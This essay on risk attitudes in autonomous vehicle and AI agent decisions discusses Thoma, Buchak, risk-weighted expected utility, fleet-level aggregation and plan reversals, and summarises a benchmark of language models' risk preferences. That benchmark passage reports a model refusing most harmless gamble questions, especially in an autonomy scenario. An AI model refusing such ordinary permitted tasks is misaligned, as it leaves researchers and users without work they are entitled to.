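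Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may be stronger when someone makes a choice that the other person would ordinarily have made. This fits the passenger, who might otherwise have been driving, better than the cyclist, who never had any control over the car. But a car that deferred only to its passenger would also be taking risks with the cyclist's safety.

Deferring to people's risk attitudes can go wrong even when they all agree. Suppose a car can either injure two cyclists slightly, with a severity of 0.9 each, or take a path on which it will certainly injure one of them, equally likely to be either, with a severity of 2. If both cyclists are risk-seeking, with r(p) = √p, the second path has a risk-weighted severity of only 0.59 for each of them, so both prefer it. Yet it guarantees more total harm and puts all of it on one person. The philosophers Nissan-Rozen and Fiat use a conflict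 of this kind to argue that people who choose for a group should sometimes apply a single attitude, either risk-neutral or risk-averse.

### Whether a risk attitude deserves deference

Suppose the car takes the gap and no one is hurt. The cyclist has lost nothing if they were cautious only to avoid injury, but if they also mind being exposed to a gamble, they still had reason to object to what the car did.

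Thoma argues that the case for deference depends on which of these descriptions is correct. If people value safety from risk for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting their values apply to their risk attitudes too. If caution is only a way of pursuing other goals, those reasons are weaker. Thoma gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces. Someone shopping for this person would do nothing wrong by taking the one on the right. Caution about injury is probably more important to a person's identity than a habit of choosing the left lettuce, but a cautious person might still be content for someone bolder to act for them.

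Common practice does not settle the question either. A 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which Thoma discusses, found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. People are more cautious for others than for themselves in some settings and less cautious in different ones.

### Buchak's case for caution on a stranger's behalf

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) argues that when you choose for someone else, you should follow their attitude to risk if you know it and choose cautiously if you don't. She imagines an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. A person could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves,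 but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk you don't know.

Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose taste you do not know. If you learned that most people prefer chocolate, you would have a good reason to buy it. But if a sizeable minority would refuse to risk the heat, the fact that most people would accept that risk is not a good reason to apply it. If she is right, a designer cannot justify a risky setting by showing that the average survey participant accepts it.

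The default is not the most extreme caution possible. Buchak separates rational attitudes, which need only be consistent, from reasonable ones. Someone who never drives because an accident is possible may be perfectly consistent, but gives too much importance to the worst case. If R is the set of reasonable risk functions, the default takes the lowest value that any of them gives to each probability:

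$$r'(p) = \min_{r \in R} r(p)$$

For example, if the reasonable functions were p^k for every k from 1 to 3, the default would be p³. For a cyclist whose attitude is unknown, the gap beside the tree would then score 1.57, and braking would still score 1.

Buchak's reason for the default is that people can demand a justification when another choice would have turned out better for them, and that the worse off they end up, the stronger the justification they are owed. "It might have been a spasm" is a poor answer to someone in intense pain from the heat, while "heat might have caused intense pain" is a better answer to someone whose spasm the ice failed to relieve. But even the second person is owed some justification, so Buchak stops short of worst-case choice. No reasonable person could demand more caution than the most cautious reasonable attitude provides.

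Buchak then uses this default attitude to risk in a theory of justice. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi asked what society people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average utility, and Rawls that they would protect the worst-off position. Buchak assumes that they have an equal chance of being anyone and take the default attitude to risk. She concludes that they would choose a society that gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others, without ignoring anyone.

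### When no manoeuvre is safe for everyone

In the shoulder case, one treatment is clearly less risky for the only person affected. In Thoma's lane-change case, neither option is less risky for everyone affected. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing both people in the other car. Whatever their attitudes to risk, the pedestrian is safer if the autonomous vehicle changes lanes and the other two are safer if it stays, so knowing those attitudes would not resolve the conflict over who bears the danger.

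Thoma thinks a regulator setting the rule for very many cars has reason to be risk-neutral. She suggests that a car acting for its individual user, without adjustable risk settings, could instead follow Buchak's principle, and she expects this would make the car risk-averse in cases like this one. But Buchak's reason for caution doesn't favour staying. If the car stays and kills the pedestrian, the pedestrian's family can ask why it accepted three times the chance of a death. If it changes lanes and kills the other two, their families can ask why it endangered two people to protect one. All the victims end up equally badly off, so it is hard to see why one side should be owed a stronger justification.

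Someone behind the veil of ignorance would prefer that the car change lanes. With an equal chance of being any of the three people, they have a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane (a third of 0.3%) and a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes (two thirds of 0.1%). Since they will either live or die, they would prefer the smaller chance of death under any increasing risk function, however cautious. The possibility of two deaths makes no difference because Buchak assumes that people behind the veil consider only their own interests. This calculation extends Buchak's argument, since she applies the veil only to societies whose outcomes are certain, and neither she nor Thoma makes it.

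A designer could instead apply the default attitude to the total number of deaths. The car would then stay in lane only if the weighting were so steep that it would also wait behind a cyclist for hours. A person with such an attitude would hardly ever travel by car, much like the person Buchak describes as unreasonable. Her principle therefore gives little support for staying in lane, although it does support caution at the fallen tree, where a crash is likely.

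### Objections to the default

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that Buchak's principle counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of denying them a chance of something better. A financial adviser who is more cautious than a client makes both a loss and a large gain less likely, and the client can complain about the reduced chance of a gain. Treating the loss as more important than the missed gain is already risk-averse.

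They and Thoma both say that Buchak does not justify this asymmetry. Buchak's 2017 paper does give a reason: worse outcomes need stronger justification. But a risk-neutral person could reject that premise as easily as the default itself, so the reason clarifies the disagreement without settling it.

Another of Buchak's examples, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote from a later paper, is closer to driving. A carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off anyway, but could repair the belts and arrive late without it, even if everyone would have preferred to take the risk. This seems right, but it may not depend on risk aversion, because a serious injury is so much worse than a late arrival that minimising expected harm could also recommend the repair. Testing the principle requires a case where the cautious option has the higher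 expected harm, as braking does at the fallen tree, and the intuition is less clear there.

Buchak finds some support for her theory in a health care study by Erik Nord. Participants gave the interests of the worst-off patients about five times as much weight as those of the best-off, but were much less cautious about risks to themselves. Her theory predicts this difference because it permits people to take more risk for themselves than they impose on others. But Nord's participants were dividing benefits between patients, so their answers could also reflect a concern for equality. Buchak accepts that a reader might prefer a milder default.

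Two other critics reject her use of the veil. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that her assumption of an equal chance of being anyone is untenable. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that the veil commits her to a way of judging uncertain prospects that can override everyone's rational preferences and can recommend an option guaranteed to produce a worse distribution.

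A small example, which is not Nebel's, shows how an option guaranteed to produce a worse distribution could be ranked higher. Two people face injuries whose severity depends on a fair coin toss, and r(p) = p² sets the weights both for risk and for being worse off.

| | Injuries if heads | Injuries if tails | Weighted harm if heads | Weighted harm if tails | Weighted harm behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
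| Option A | 8 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Option B | 6.9 and 6.9 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 |

Option B produces the better distribution whichever way the coin lands. But someone behind the veil knows neither who they will be nor how the coin will land, so they face four equally likely injuries under each option. Ranking all four together makes option A look better. A car's manoeuvres always have uncertain results, so a designer using the veil would have to deal with this problem.

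### Representatives, tools and reckless drivers

How far an AI agent should copy its user's attitude to risk also depends on whether it is what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a representative or a tool. A representative, like a lawyer or a personal assistant, acts in someone's place, and other people take its actions to express that person's wishes. An AI agent that writes emails in a user's name would represent the user badly if it were much bolder or more timid than they are. A tool only has to produce good results, so its developers can choose its attitude to risk or offer a few versions.

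They compare such versions to the investment portfolios that a bank offers savers. In one bank's illustration, based on returns from 1970 to 2014, the conservative portfolio earned 8.1% a year and lost at most 14.0%, while the aggressive one earned 10.0% and lost at most 44.4%. Savers can see from these records what each attitude to risk involves. None of the portfolios consists entirely of shares.

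A self-driving car seems closer to a tool, since few people would think its position in the lane expresses its passenger's views. A manufacturer could still offer a choice of settings and publish how often each led to delays, hard braking and injuries. Thoma notes that people who favour letting users adjust a car's ethics have reason to let them adjust its attitude to risk too. The comparison with savings fails because a passenger who picks a bold setting also endangers cyclists, whereas an investor who picks the aggressive portfolio mostly risks their own money.

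Clatterbuck and colleagues would not fit a car to a reckless driver's attitudes. They accept that drivers may differ in how cautious they are, but only within limits that rule out driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit or cutting across lanes, even if the user wants to. For an agent that otherwise copies its user, they describe "guardrails" that keep it from adopting unreasonable attitudes. Developers have duties to everyone their product affects, and they share responsibility for what it does.

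A cautious attitude can also produce reckless driving if it concerns the wrong outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. The car calculates that speeding gives the best chance of arriving on time, so it drives dangerously. A designer who applies risk weighting to a planner's total cost, including delay, could create a similar problem, because a risk-averse rule gives extra weight to whatever outcomes are scored as bad.

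Developers who do not know their users' attitudes to risk have to choose a default, and Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing between two tests for tuberculosis. One test misses 10% of infections and gives a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and the other has these rates reversed. If leaving a sick person untreated is worse than treating a healthy one, the second test is better. Similarly, a developer should default to caution if exposing users to a loss is worse than costing them a chance of something good. The duty to take reasonable care favours caution, but they do not think it always outweighs other considerations, and they say the choice also depends partly on the developer's own attitude to risk.

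Automatic braking involves the same choice between errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and was using another that delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour, so it would cover about 17 metres in that second. Critics noted that the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash, and would otherwise hand control to the human driver. Braking too late to avoid a crash can still make it less severe, so this condition ignored severity, just as minimising collision probability does. Uber's engineers had in effect chosen an attitude to risk for everyone on the road, and fewer false alarms mainly benefited the company and the people in the car.

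### The risk attitudes of current AI agents

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) measured the risk attitudes that language models show when nobody specifies one. All its gambles had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would weigh a 0.1% chance of a death. The paper also did not test the planners that drive cars.

In the basic task, a model chooses between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, each with a 50% chance. The researchers varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15 and asked each question 50 times. They estimated the certainty equivalent, which is the fixed amount that the model treats as equal in value to the gamble. A lower certainty equivalent means more risk aversion. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the estimate for a risk-neutral model is about 9.5, because the amounts rise in whole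 tokens and the model may choose the gamble over 9 tokens but accept 10.

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It changed less steadily between versions of the smaller models, but every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a token of risk neutrality. If every token is equally valuable, even GPT-4.1's figure implies r(p) = p^k with k of only about 1.4. A car with that risk function would still change lanes in Thoma's case.

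The researchers also asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a human whose preferences they had to estimate, and for another AI system.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
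| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

Five models (Opus 5, Gemini, Llama, Kimi and GLM) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four made no clear distinction, as if risk neutrality were required whoever was affected. The five models' extra caution fits the deferential view, since most people are somewhat risk-averse and the instructions asked the models to estimate the person's preferences. It also fits a cautious default like Buchak's, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

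Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more risk-neutral because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. Most of the older models could do the calculation too, but details of the situation overrode it more often. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the situation entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

Calculating expected value also makes answers more stable, because the result doesn't depend on the question's wording. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as much more stable than its rivals, but the table measures variation, so Opus 5's larger figures mean it was less stable. When researchers repeated the same question, Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

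GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5 also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but it would give up about 8% of the average value to avoid the risk when gambles were worth $10 million. Over the same range, Sonnet 5's figure rose from about 10% to 24%.

Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend in realistic scenarios. In one scenario, the model had to invest teachers' pensions either in a fund returning about 6% a year or in one with equal chances of returning 12% and 2%. Opus 5 often chose the safer fund, and in one answer it explained that the teachers had not consented to the gamble. This is close to Buchak's argument, although the researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also cautious about the pensions but stayed close to risk-neutral in most other scenarios.

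The researchers left a newer model, Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. It refused 69% of the time when choosing tokens for a human. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the question listed the gamble first and 1% of the time when it listed the certain option first. A car's planner cannot refuse like this, because a moving car keeps going if the planner makes no choice.

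## Judging one manoeuvre or the whole fleet

Hardly any driver will face a choice like Thoma's lane change more than once, but the designer of a self-driving car makes that choice in advance for every car that runs the software. Thoma argues that risk aversion can therefore be reasonable for the driver and unreasonable for the designer, even though the probabilities and the people in danger are the same.

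Thoma calls a car a moral proxy when it decides on behalf of a human. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which human the car is deciding for. It could act for a "low-level" agent, such as its user or the person who would otherwise have been driving, or for a "high-level" agent, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, who controls how a great many cars behave. Which agent it acts for determines whether to frame the decision as a single encounter or as a rule with a total number of victims. The agent the car acts for is not necessarily the one to blame. A designer could program cars according to a best guess at their users' values, give the users no control, and still bear most of the responsibility.

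### One hundred thousand lane choices

Thoma imagines a high-level agent who must make 100,000 lane-change decisions at once. The same rule applies to all of them, and the outcome of one does not affect the others. The expected number of deaths is 300 if every car stays in its lane and 200 if every car changes lanes.

The actual totals would probably be close to these figures. The standard deviation is about 17 deaths for staying and 20 for changing lanes, where each crash kills two people. Thoma puts the chance of more than 250 deaths at about 0.7% if the cars change lanes, and the chance of fewer than 250 at under 0.1% if they stay. The binomial distribution gives 0.14% for the second figure, but the difference doesn't affect her argument. She concludes that staying would be unreasonably risk-averse for someone deciding all the cases together.

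How certain the better result is depends on the number of encounters.

| Encounters | Expected deaths, staying | Expected deaths, changing | Chance that staying causes fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.01% |

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, 100,000 encounters would mean one every 2,000 miles and at least 200 deaths, and no company could keep operating with that record. Choices this dangerous must be much rarer, so a single manufacturer's total is probably closer to the first row of the table than to the last. A regulator who sets rules for all manufacturers over many years can more reasonably treat the overall outcome as nearly certain.

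### The case for each standpoint

Thoma gives two main arguments for the user's standpoint. The first is that if users have to answer for what a car does, it seems unfair to program it with choices that only make sense for a whole fleet. German law, for example, makes individual users liable for damage that parking distance control systems cause. The second is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies and governments should not impose one view on everyone when they could let individuals choose. Thoma adds that users are closer to the harm, because they decide to take the car out, may see the accident, and have to live with the memory.

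The second argument is weak in the lane-change case, because the user is safe whichever manoeuvre the car makes. Leaving the setting to the user therefore gives the decision to the only person who faces no physical risk. Thoma also rejects the related argument that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic, because a rule can be paternalistic towards users only if the choice was theirs to begin with, and that is the point in dispute.

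The main argument for the designer's standpoint is that designers do make the compound choice. To build cars that act for risk-averse users, they would have to ignore consequences they can foresee. Thoma also cites an argument from luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. If two people use identical cars in the same way, and only one of the cars ever encounters a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to hold only the unlucky user responsible. This is a reason to place responsibility at a higher level.

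If cars act for their users, more people will almost certainly die overall, and regulators should not step in to prevent those deaths. If cars act for designers or regulators, they will sometimes do things their users would reject even after careful thought. Governments and technology companies would also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make.

Thoma rejects two ways of avoiding the choice. The first is to appeal to a common rule, which users sometimes have reason to accept because each of them does better if everyone follows it. For instance, if all users could pick a selfish setting, they might all end up worse off than under a compulsory altruistic one. But the lane changes are independent, so a risk-averse user gains nothing in any encounter from other cars being risk-neutral. The second is to say that users and designers share responsibility. This doesn't help because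 they have to agree on whether a decision concerns one encounter or 100,000 before they can negotiate over it.

### Applying REU to the fleet's total

Thoma's argument relies on a better result being nearly certain. We can check whether risk-weighted expected utility (REU) supports the same conclusion by applying it to the total number of deaths, which Thoma does not do.

With r(p) = p^k, the score is again the expected worst of k draws, but each draw is now a possible death toll for the whole fleet. The sum of many independent encounters approximately follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected largest of k draws from it is

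$$H_w \approx \mu + m_k\,\sigma$$

where m_k is the expected largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for k = 2 and about 3.02 for k = 480, the level of risk aversion at which a single lane change reverses.

| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 300 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Risk-weighted deaths, k = 2 | 310 | 211 |
| Risk-weighted deaths, k = 480 | 352 | 260 |

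The approximation is slightly too low in the last row, because very high totals are a little more likely than a normal distribution implies. Correcting for this gives about 354 and 263. Changing lanes has the lower score in every row, because the expected totals grow in proportion to the number of encounters, while the standard deviations grow only with its square root. For 100,000 encounters, staying in lane would have the lower score only if k were a number with more than 70 digits.

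Much smaller fleets are also enough to reverse the choice under strong risk aversion. With k = 1,000, staying is clearly better for a single encounter, scoring 0.95 against 1.26 for changing. For the total of about 3,000 encounters, changing already has the lower score.

Moderate risk aversion favours changing lanes from either standpoint, so with r(p) = p² the moral proxy problem makes no difference to Thoma's driving example. It does matter when the choice is between a small risk and a certain delay. In the earlier example of waiting 75 seconds behind a cyclist, a car that applies r(p) = p² to a single encounter waits, although overtaking has the lower expected cost. If the rule is applied to the total across all the fleet's encounters, it favours overtaking only after about 65 million of them, when expected deaths from overtaking pass 1.3. With fewer encounters, the fleet still faces mainly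 a small chance of a loss, and r(p) = p² gives that loss much more than its proportional weight. The number of accidents a designer can expect therefore matters more than the number of decisions.

### Adding up each person's risk

As at the fallen tree, a designer could instead score each person's risk separately and add the results. With one risk function for everyone and only deaths to count, the score is

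$$\sum_i w(p_i)$$

Such a rule is somewhat appealing for public policy because each person bears only their own risk. Thoma (2025) notes in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* that economists who assess treatments have traditionally been risk-neutral, even though people in the population may not be.

In the compound lane change, suppose different people are at risk in each encounter. Staying exposes 100,000 pedestrians to a 0.3% risk each, and changing exposes 200,000 car occupants to a 0.1% risk each. The score for the fleet is 100,000 times the score for one encounter, so repetition never changes the ranking. With the steep weight w(p) = p^0.6, staying scores 3,064 and changing scores 3,170, so the cars would stay in their lane even though about 100 more people would almost certainly die than if they changed lanes.

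This rule also gives the same result whether or not people die together. Suppose the two people in the other car were in separate cars, but at most one of them could crash. Each person would still have a 0.1% chance of dying, so the sum would be the same. If REU is applied to the number of deaths with k = 480, however, the score for changing lanes falls from 0.76 to 0.62 when a double death is no longer possible. A designer who adds up individual risks therefore cannot account for a wish to rule out a double death.

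The result also depends on treating pedestrians and car occupants as separate groups. If the encounters are spread evenly over people who are sometimes on foot and sometimes in cars, changing lanes cuts everyone's chance of dying by a third. The sum then favours changing lanes, as the veil of ignorance did.

### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson questioned in *Risk and Uncertainty* whether repetition makes a risk more acceptable. He had offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused but said he would take 100 such bets, because he would then be almost sure to come out ahead. The chance of losing money on 100 bets is about 0.04%.

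Samuelson proved that accepting a series of bets is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the last bet regardless of earlier results. The second-to-last bet is then effectively the last, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson also warned against relying on a high chance of coming out ahead, because a longer series makes a loss less likely but increases the greatest possible loss. Insurers reduce each owner's risk by dividing it among more owners. Insuring more ships adds risks, and so does expanding a vehicle fleet.

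Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019) shows that REU can make sense of the colleague's answer. If r(p) = p² and he values every dollar equally, one bet is worth −$25 to him, so he refuses it. Thoma gives the value of 100 bets as $4,004.56. An exact calculation gives about $4,155, but the series is very attractive on either figure. Under the same assumptions, he would refuse two bets but accept three, which fits Samuelson's report that the real colleague turned down two.

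Thoma's rescue case has the same structure, with lives in place of hundreds of dollars. Choosing a 50% chance of saving three people over saving one for certain either gains two lives or loses one. A rescue centre with r(p) = p² would therefore choose the certain rescue if it considered one such choice alone or two together, and the uncertain rescue if it considered three or more together.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* turns this apparent success into an objection to REU. Thoma imagines someone who can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a less reliable train that sometimes leaves time for a coffee. If the values are like those in Samuelson's bet, a person with r(p) = p² cycles when planning two days together and takes the train when planning three. Thoma argues that a rational person should consider all the choices of a lifetime together, and over that many small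 risks REU's recommendations nearly match those of expected utility. If people may instead group their choices however they like, the risk function no longer determines what they should do. The argument also depends on a person sticking to a long-term plan. A designer relies less on that assumption, because the software applies the same rule in every car.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, the philosopher Michael Zhao extends the argument to series of different decisions, which fit a fleet better than exact repetition does. Zhao argues that nearly everyone should prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher expected value, unless one decision outweighs the rest.

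Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, proves that REU with a continuous risk function eventually agrees with expected value if one option has the higher expectation and the repetitions are independent. But no number of repetitions is enough for every risk function. Wilkinson objects that the exceptions include rare decisions with very high stakes, where choosing the right theory matters most. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, also finds that the strongest version of the large-numbers argument depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion have reason to doubt.

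An exponential severity scale is another exception, because its scores for independent risks simply add up. With λ = 0.7, just above the point at which a single car stays in its lane, the entropic risk measure for the fleet is 434 deaths for staying and 436 for changing, so the cars stay in their lane even at fleet level. But this scale treats an uncertain total of about 200 deaths, with a standard deviation of only 20, as slightly worse than 435 certain deaths, a judgement few designers would defend. Expected utility does not always require the same choice for many risks as for one. *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) recounts that later economists found people who maximise expected utility and would accept many bets together that they would refuse singly.

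The aggregation argument also fails against a designer who thinks that a double death is a worse kind of accident, because that designer adds up severity one accident at a time. With an exponent of 1.6, the fleet's total severity is 300 for staying and 303 for changing, each 100,000 times the figure for a single encounter.

### Other risks in the background

If REU has to cover unrelated risks as well, even a single car acting for its user may have no reason to stay in lane. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out that a "certain" million dollars is never certain to make someone's life go well, because illness, a lawsuit or a market crash could still ruin it. Grouping outcomes can change their REU, so Thoma and Weisberg argue that a person who uses the theory has to include everything they care about.

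Thoma and Weisberg apply this to the Allais lotteries by adding a normal distribution to each prize. Suppose that a million dollars has a utility of 1, five million has a utility of 2, and the rest of life adds or subtracts an amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(p) = p², the once-certain million (L4) is worth 0.887 and the riskier lottery (L3) is worth 0.900. The person now prefers L3 to L4 and still prefers L1 to L2, as an expected utility maximiser would. With r(p) = p^k and a standard deviation of 0.2, they found no value of k that restored the usual Allais choices. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of k from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restored them.

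The same reasoning applies to one lane change. Suppose about 1,600 other people will die on the country's roads this year, with a standard deviation of 40. If the driver applies REU with k = 480 to the whole year's deaths, staying in lane adds 0.0031 to the score and changing adds 0.0022. The driver should change lanes, even though the two options were almost tied when considered alone. The background is so uncertain that two more deaths in one crash hardly affect the overall spread.

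Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) generalise the problem in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They show that, with plausible background risk, no theory, including rank-dependent theories such as REU, can be averse to small gambles, respect stochastic dominance and also account for background risk. Tarsney (2018) similarly argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that, with enough background uncertainty, stochastic dominance alone supports many of the choices that maximise expected value.

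One option is to leave background deaths out of the calculation. A driver might care about the deaths they cause, and not about the yearly total for the whole country. The number of strangers who die elsewhere does seem irrelevant to what this car should do next. But the driver then needs a reason to count this encounter separately from all the other risks they impose. Thoma and Weisberg object that the freedom to choose which risks to count together would make REU's advice depend heavily on how someone happens to describe a decision. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defended REU's treatment of the Allais choices, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) found technical and philosophical problems with both of Buchak's replies.

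### A fault that every car shares

The fleet argument assumes that the cars' outcomes are independent, but thousands of cars run the same software. Zhao notes in a footnote that if one coin toss settled all 100 of Samuelson's bets, the series would be a single bet to win $20,000 or lose $10,000. Nobody who refused the small bet would accept this larger one.

A shared software fault could have the same effect. Suppose the 0.1% chance of a crash when changing lanes comes entirely from a possible error in how the software estimates the speed of cars behind. There is a 1% chance the error exists. If it does, every car has it, and 10% of lane changes end in a crash that kills two people. Otherwise, nobody dies. The chance of a crash in any one encounter is still 0.1%, and the expected total for 100,000 encounters is still 200 deaths, but the actual total will be either zero or about 20,000.

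With r(p) = p², the 1% chance has a weight of 0.0199, so changing lanes scores 0.0199 × 20,000 = 398. The table also shows a mixed case, in which half the risk comes from the shared fault and half is independent.

| Rule and source of risk | Deaths without the fault | Deaths with the fault | Expected deaths | Risk-weighted deaths, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, independent | about 300 | – | 300 | 310 |
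| Change lanes, independent | about 200 | – | 200 | 211 |
| Change lanes, half shared | about 100 | about 10,100 | 200 | 307 |
| Change lanes, all shared | 0 | about 20,000 | 200 | 398 |

When the crash risk is entirely shared, a designer with moderate risk aversion keeps the cars in their lane. A driver with the same risk function who considers only one encounter still changes lanes. This reverses Thoma's contrast, because the designer, who considers the whole fleet, is now more cautious than the driver. The switch happens when slightly more than half of the crash risk is shared.

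Conditional value at risk (CVaR) changes in the same way. With a 10% tail, it gave the same ranking as expected harm for a single lane change. For the fleet's total, the CVaR of staying in lane is about 330. The CVaR of changing lanes is 235 if the crashes are independent and 2,000 if they all depend on the shared fault.

Smaller shared errors need not reverse the choice. Suppose engineers have misjudged the crash risk for the whole fleet, and the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%. With r(p) = p², changing lanes scores about 304, still slightly less than the 310 for staying. The rare, severe fault matters more because r(p) = p² nearly doubles the weight of a 1% chance but multiplies the weight of a 50% chance by only 1.5.

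The figure of 20,000 deaths also depends on nobody intervening. If the manufacturer noticed the fault and withdrew the rule after 1,000 lane changes, about 200 people would have died, and changing lanes would again have the lower score. A fault that causes crashes in 10% of lane changes should be easy to notice, while one that only doubles a very small risk could go undetected for much longer.

The risk of staying in lane can also come from a shared fault, such as software that fails to recognise people who stumble. If a fault with a 1% chance accounted for the entire 0.3% risk to pedestrians, staying would score 597, and changing lanes would be better even if all of its own risk came from a shared fault. To apply REU at fleet level, a designer would therefore need to estimate how much of each manoeuvre's risk comes from faults shared by all the cars.

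## Keeping a risk-weighted plan consistent while replanning

The best plan under risk-weighted expected utility (REU) depends on which risks the planner counts together. Within a single car, that set changes several times a second, because each time the planner recomputes, it drops the futures that can no longer happen. A rank-dependent score such as REU can then make the car abandon its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

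### How the reversal happens

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a parked van, and there is a 1% chance that a cyclist pulls out from behind it. If that happens, the car can either brake hard, which is certain to cause an injury of severity 1, or swerve, which has a 15% chance of causing an injury of severity 5 and otherwise hurts nobody. If the cyclist does not appear, nobody is hurt.

| | Brake | Swerve |
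|---|---|---|
| Expected harm, before the cyclist appears | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| Expected harm, afterwards | 1 | 0.75 |
| Risk-weighted harm, r(p) = p², before | 0.0199 | 0.0150 |
| Risk-weighted harm, r(p) = p², afterwards | 1 | 1.39 |

Before the cyclist pulls out, a plan to brake carries a 1% chance of harm 1. That chance has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so braking scores 0.0199. A plan to swerve carries a 0.15% chance of harm 5, which has a weight of 0.0030. Swerving therefore scores 0.0150, and the planner selects it because the score is lower. Once the cyclist pulls out, swerving carries a 15% chance of a crash, which has a weight of 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775. Swerving now scores 1.39 and braking scores 1, so the car brakes.

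The original plan already allowed for the cyclist appearing, and the estimated danger of swerving never changed. The plan reverses because the risk weighting nearly cancels out when comparing two rare accidents but matters when an accident is likely. Before the cyclist appears, both accidents are rare, so the plan matches the one that minimizes expected harm. With these severities, the car reverses its plan whenever the chance of a crash from swerving is between about 10.6% and 19.9%.

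In real traffic, the cyclist's intentions would become clear gradually. If the planner raises its 1% estimate as the front wheel comes into view, it switches from swerving to braking when the probability passes 56%. By then the car may have spent a second moving into position for a swerve. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) with a 10% tail reverses more sharply. It scores swerving at 0.075 and braking at 0.1 beforehand, but swerving at 5 and braking at 1 afterwards.

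### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

Economists and philosophers have long used reversals like this one to argue for expected utility. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or stop being a consequentialist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Hammond's consequentialism is demanding, since it requires, as quoted in Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), that the structure of a decision tree make no difference to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. The car violates this requirement because it swerves if it must commit before the cyclist appears and brakes if it can decide afterwards, although the possible results are the same in both cases. In a later paper, Hammond started from a different idea, that a rational plan should avoid regrettable consequences,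 and again derived the independence axiom and a version of the sure-thing principle.

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that inconsistency is harmful, by describing a series of offers that leads a person to pay for what they could have kept for free. Briggs's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two such series for someone who follows REU, one that works on a person who ignores their own future changes of mind and one that works on a person who foresees them.

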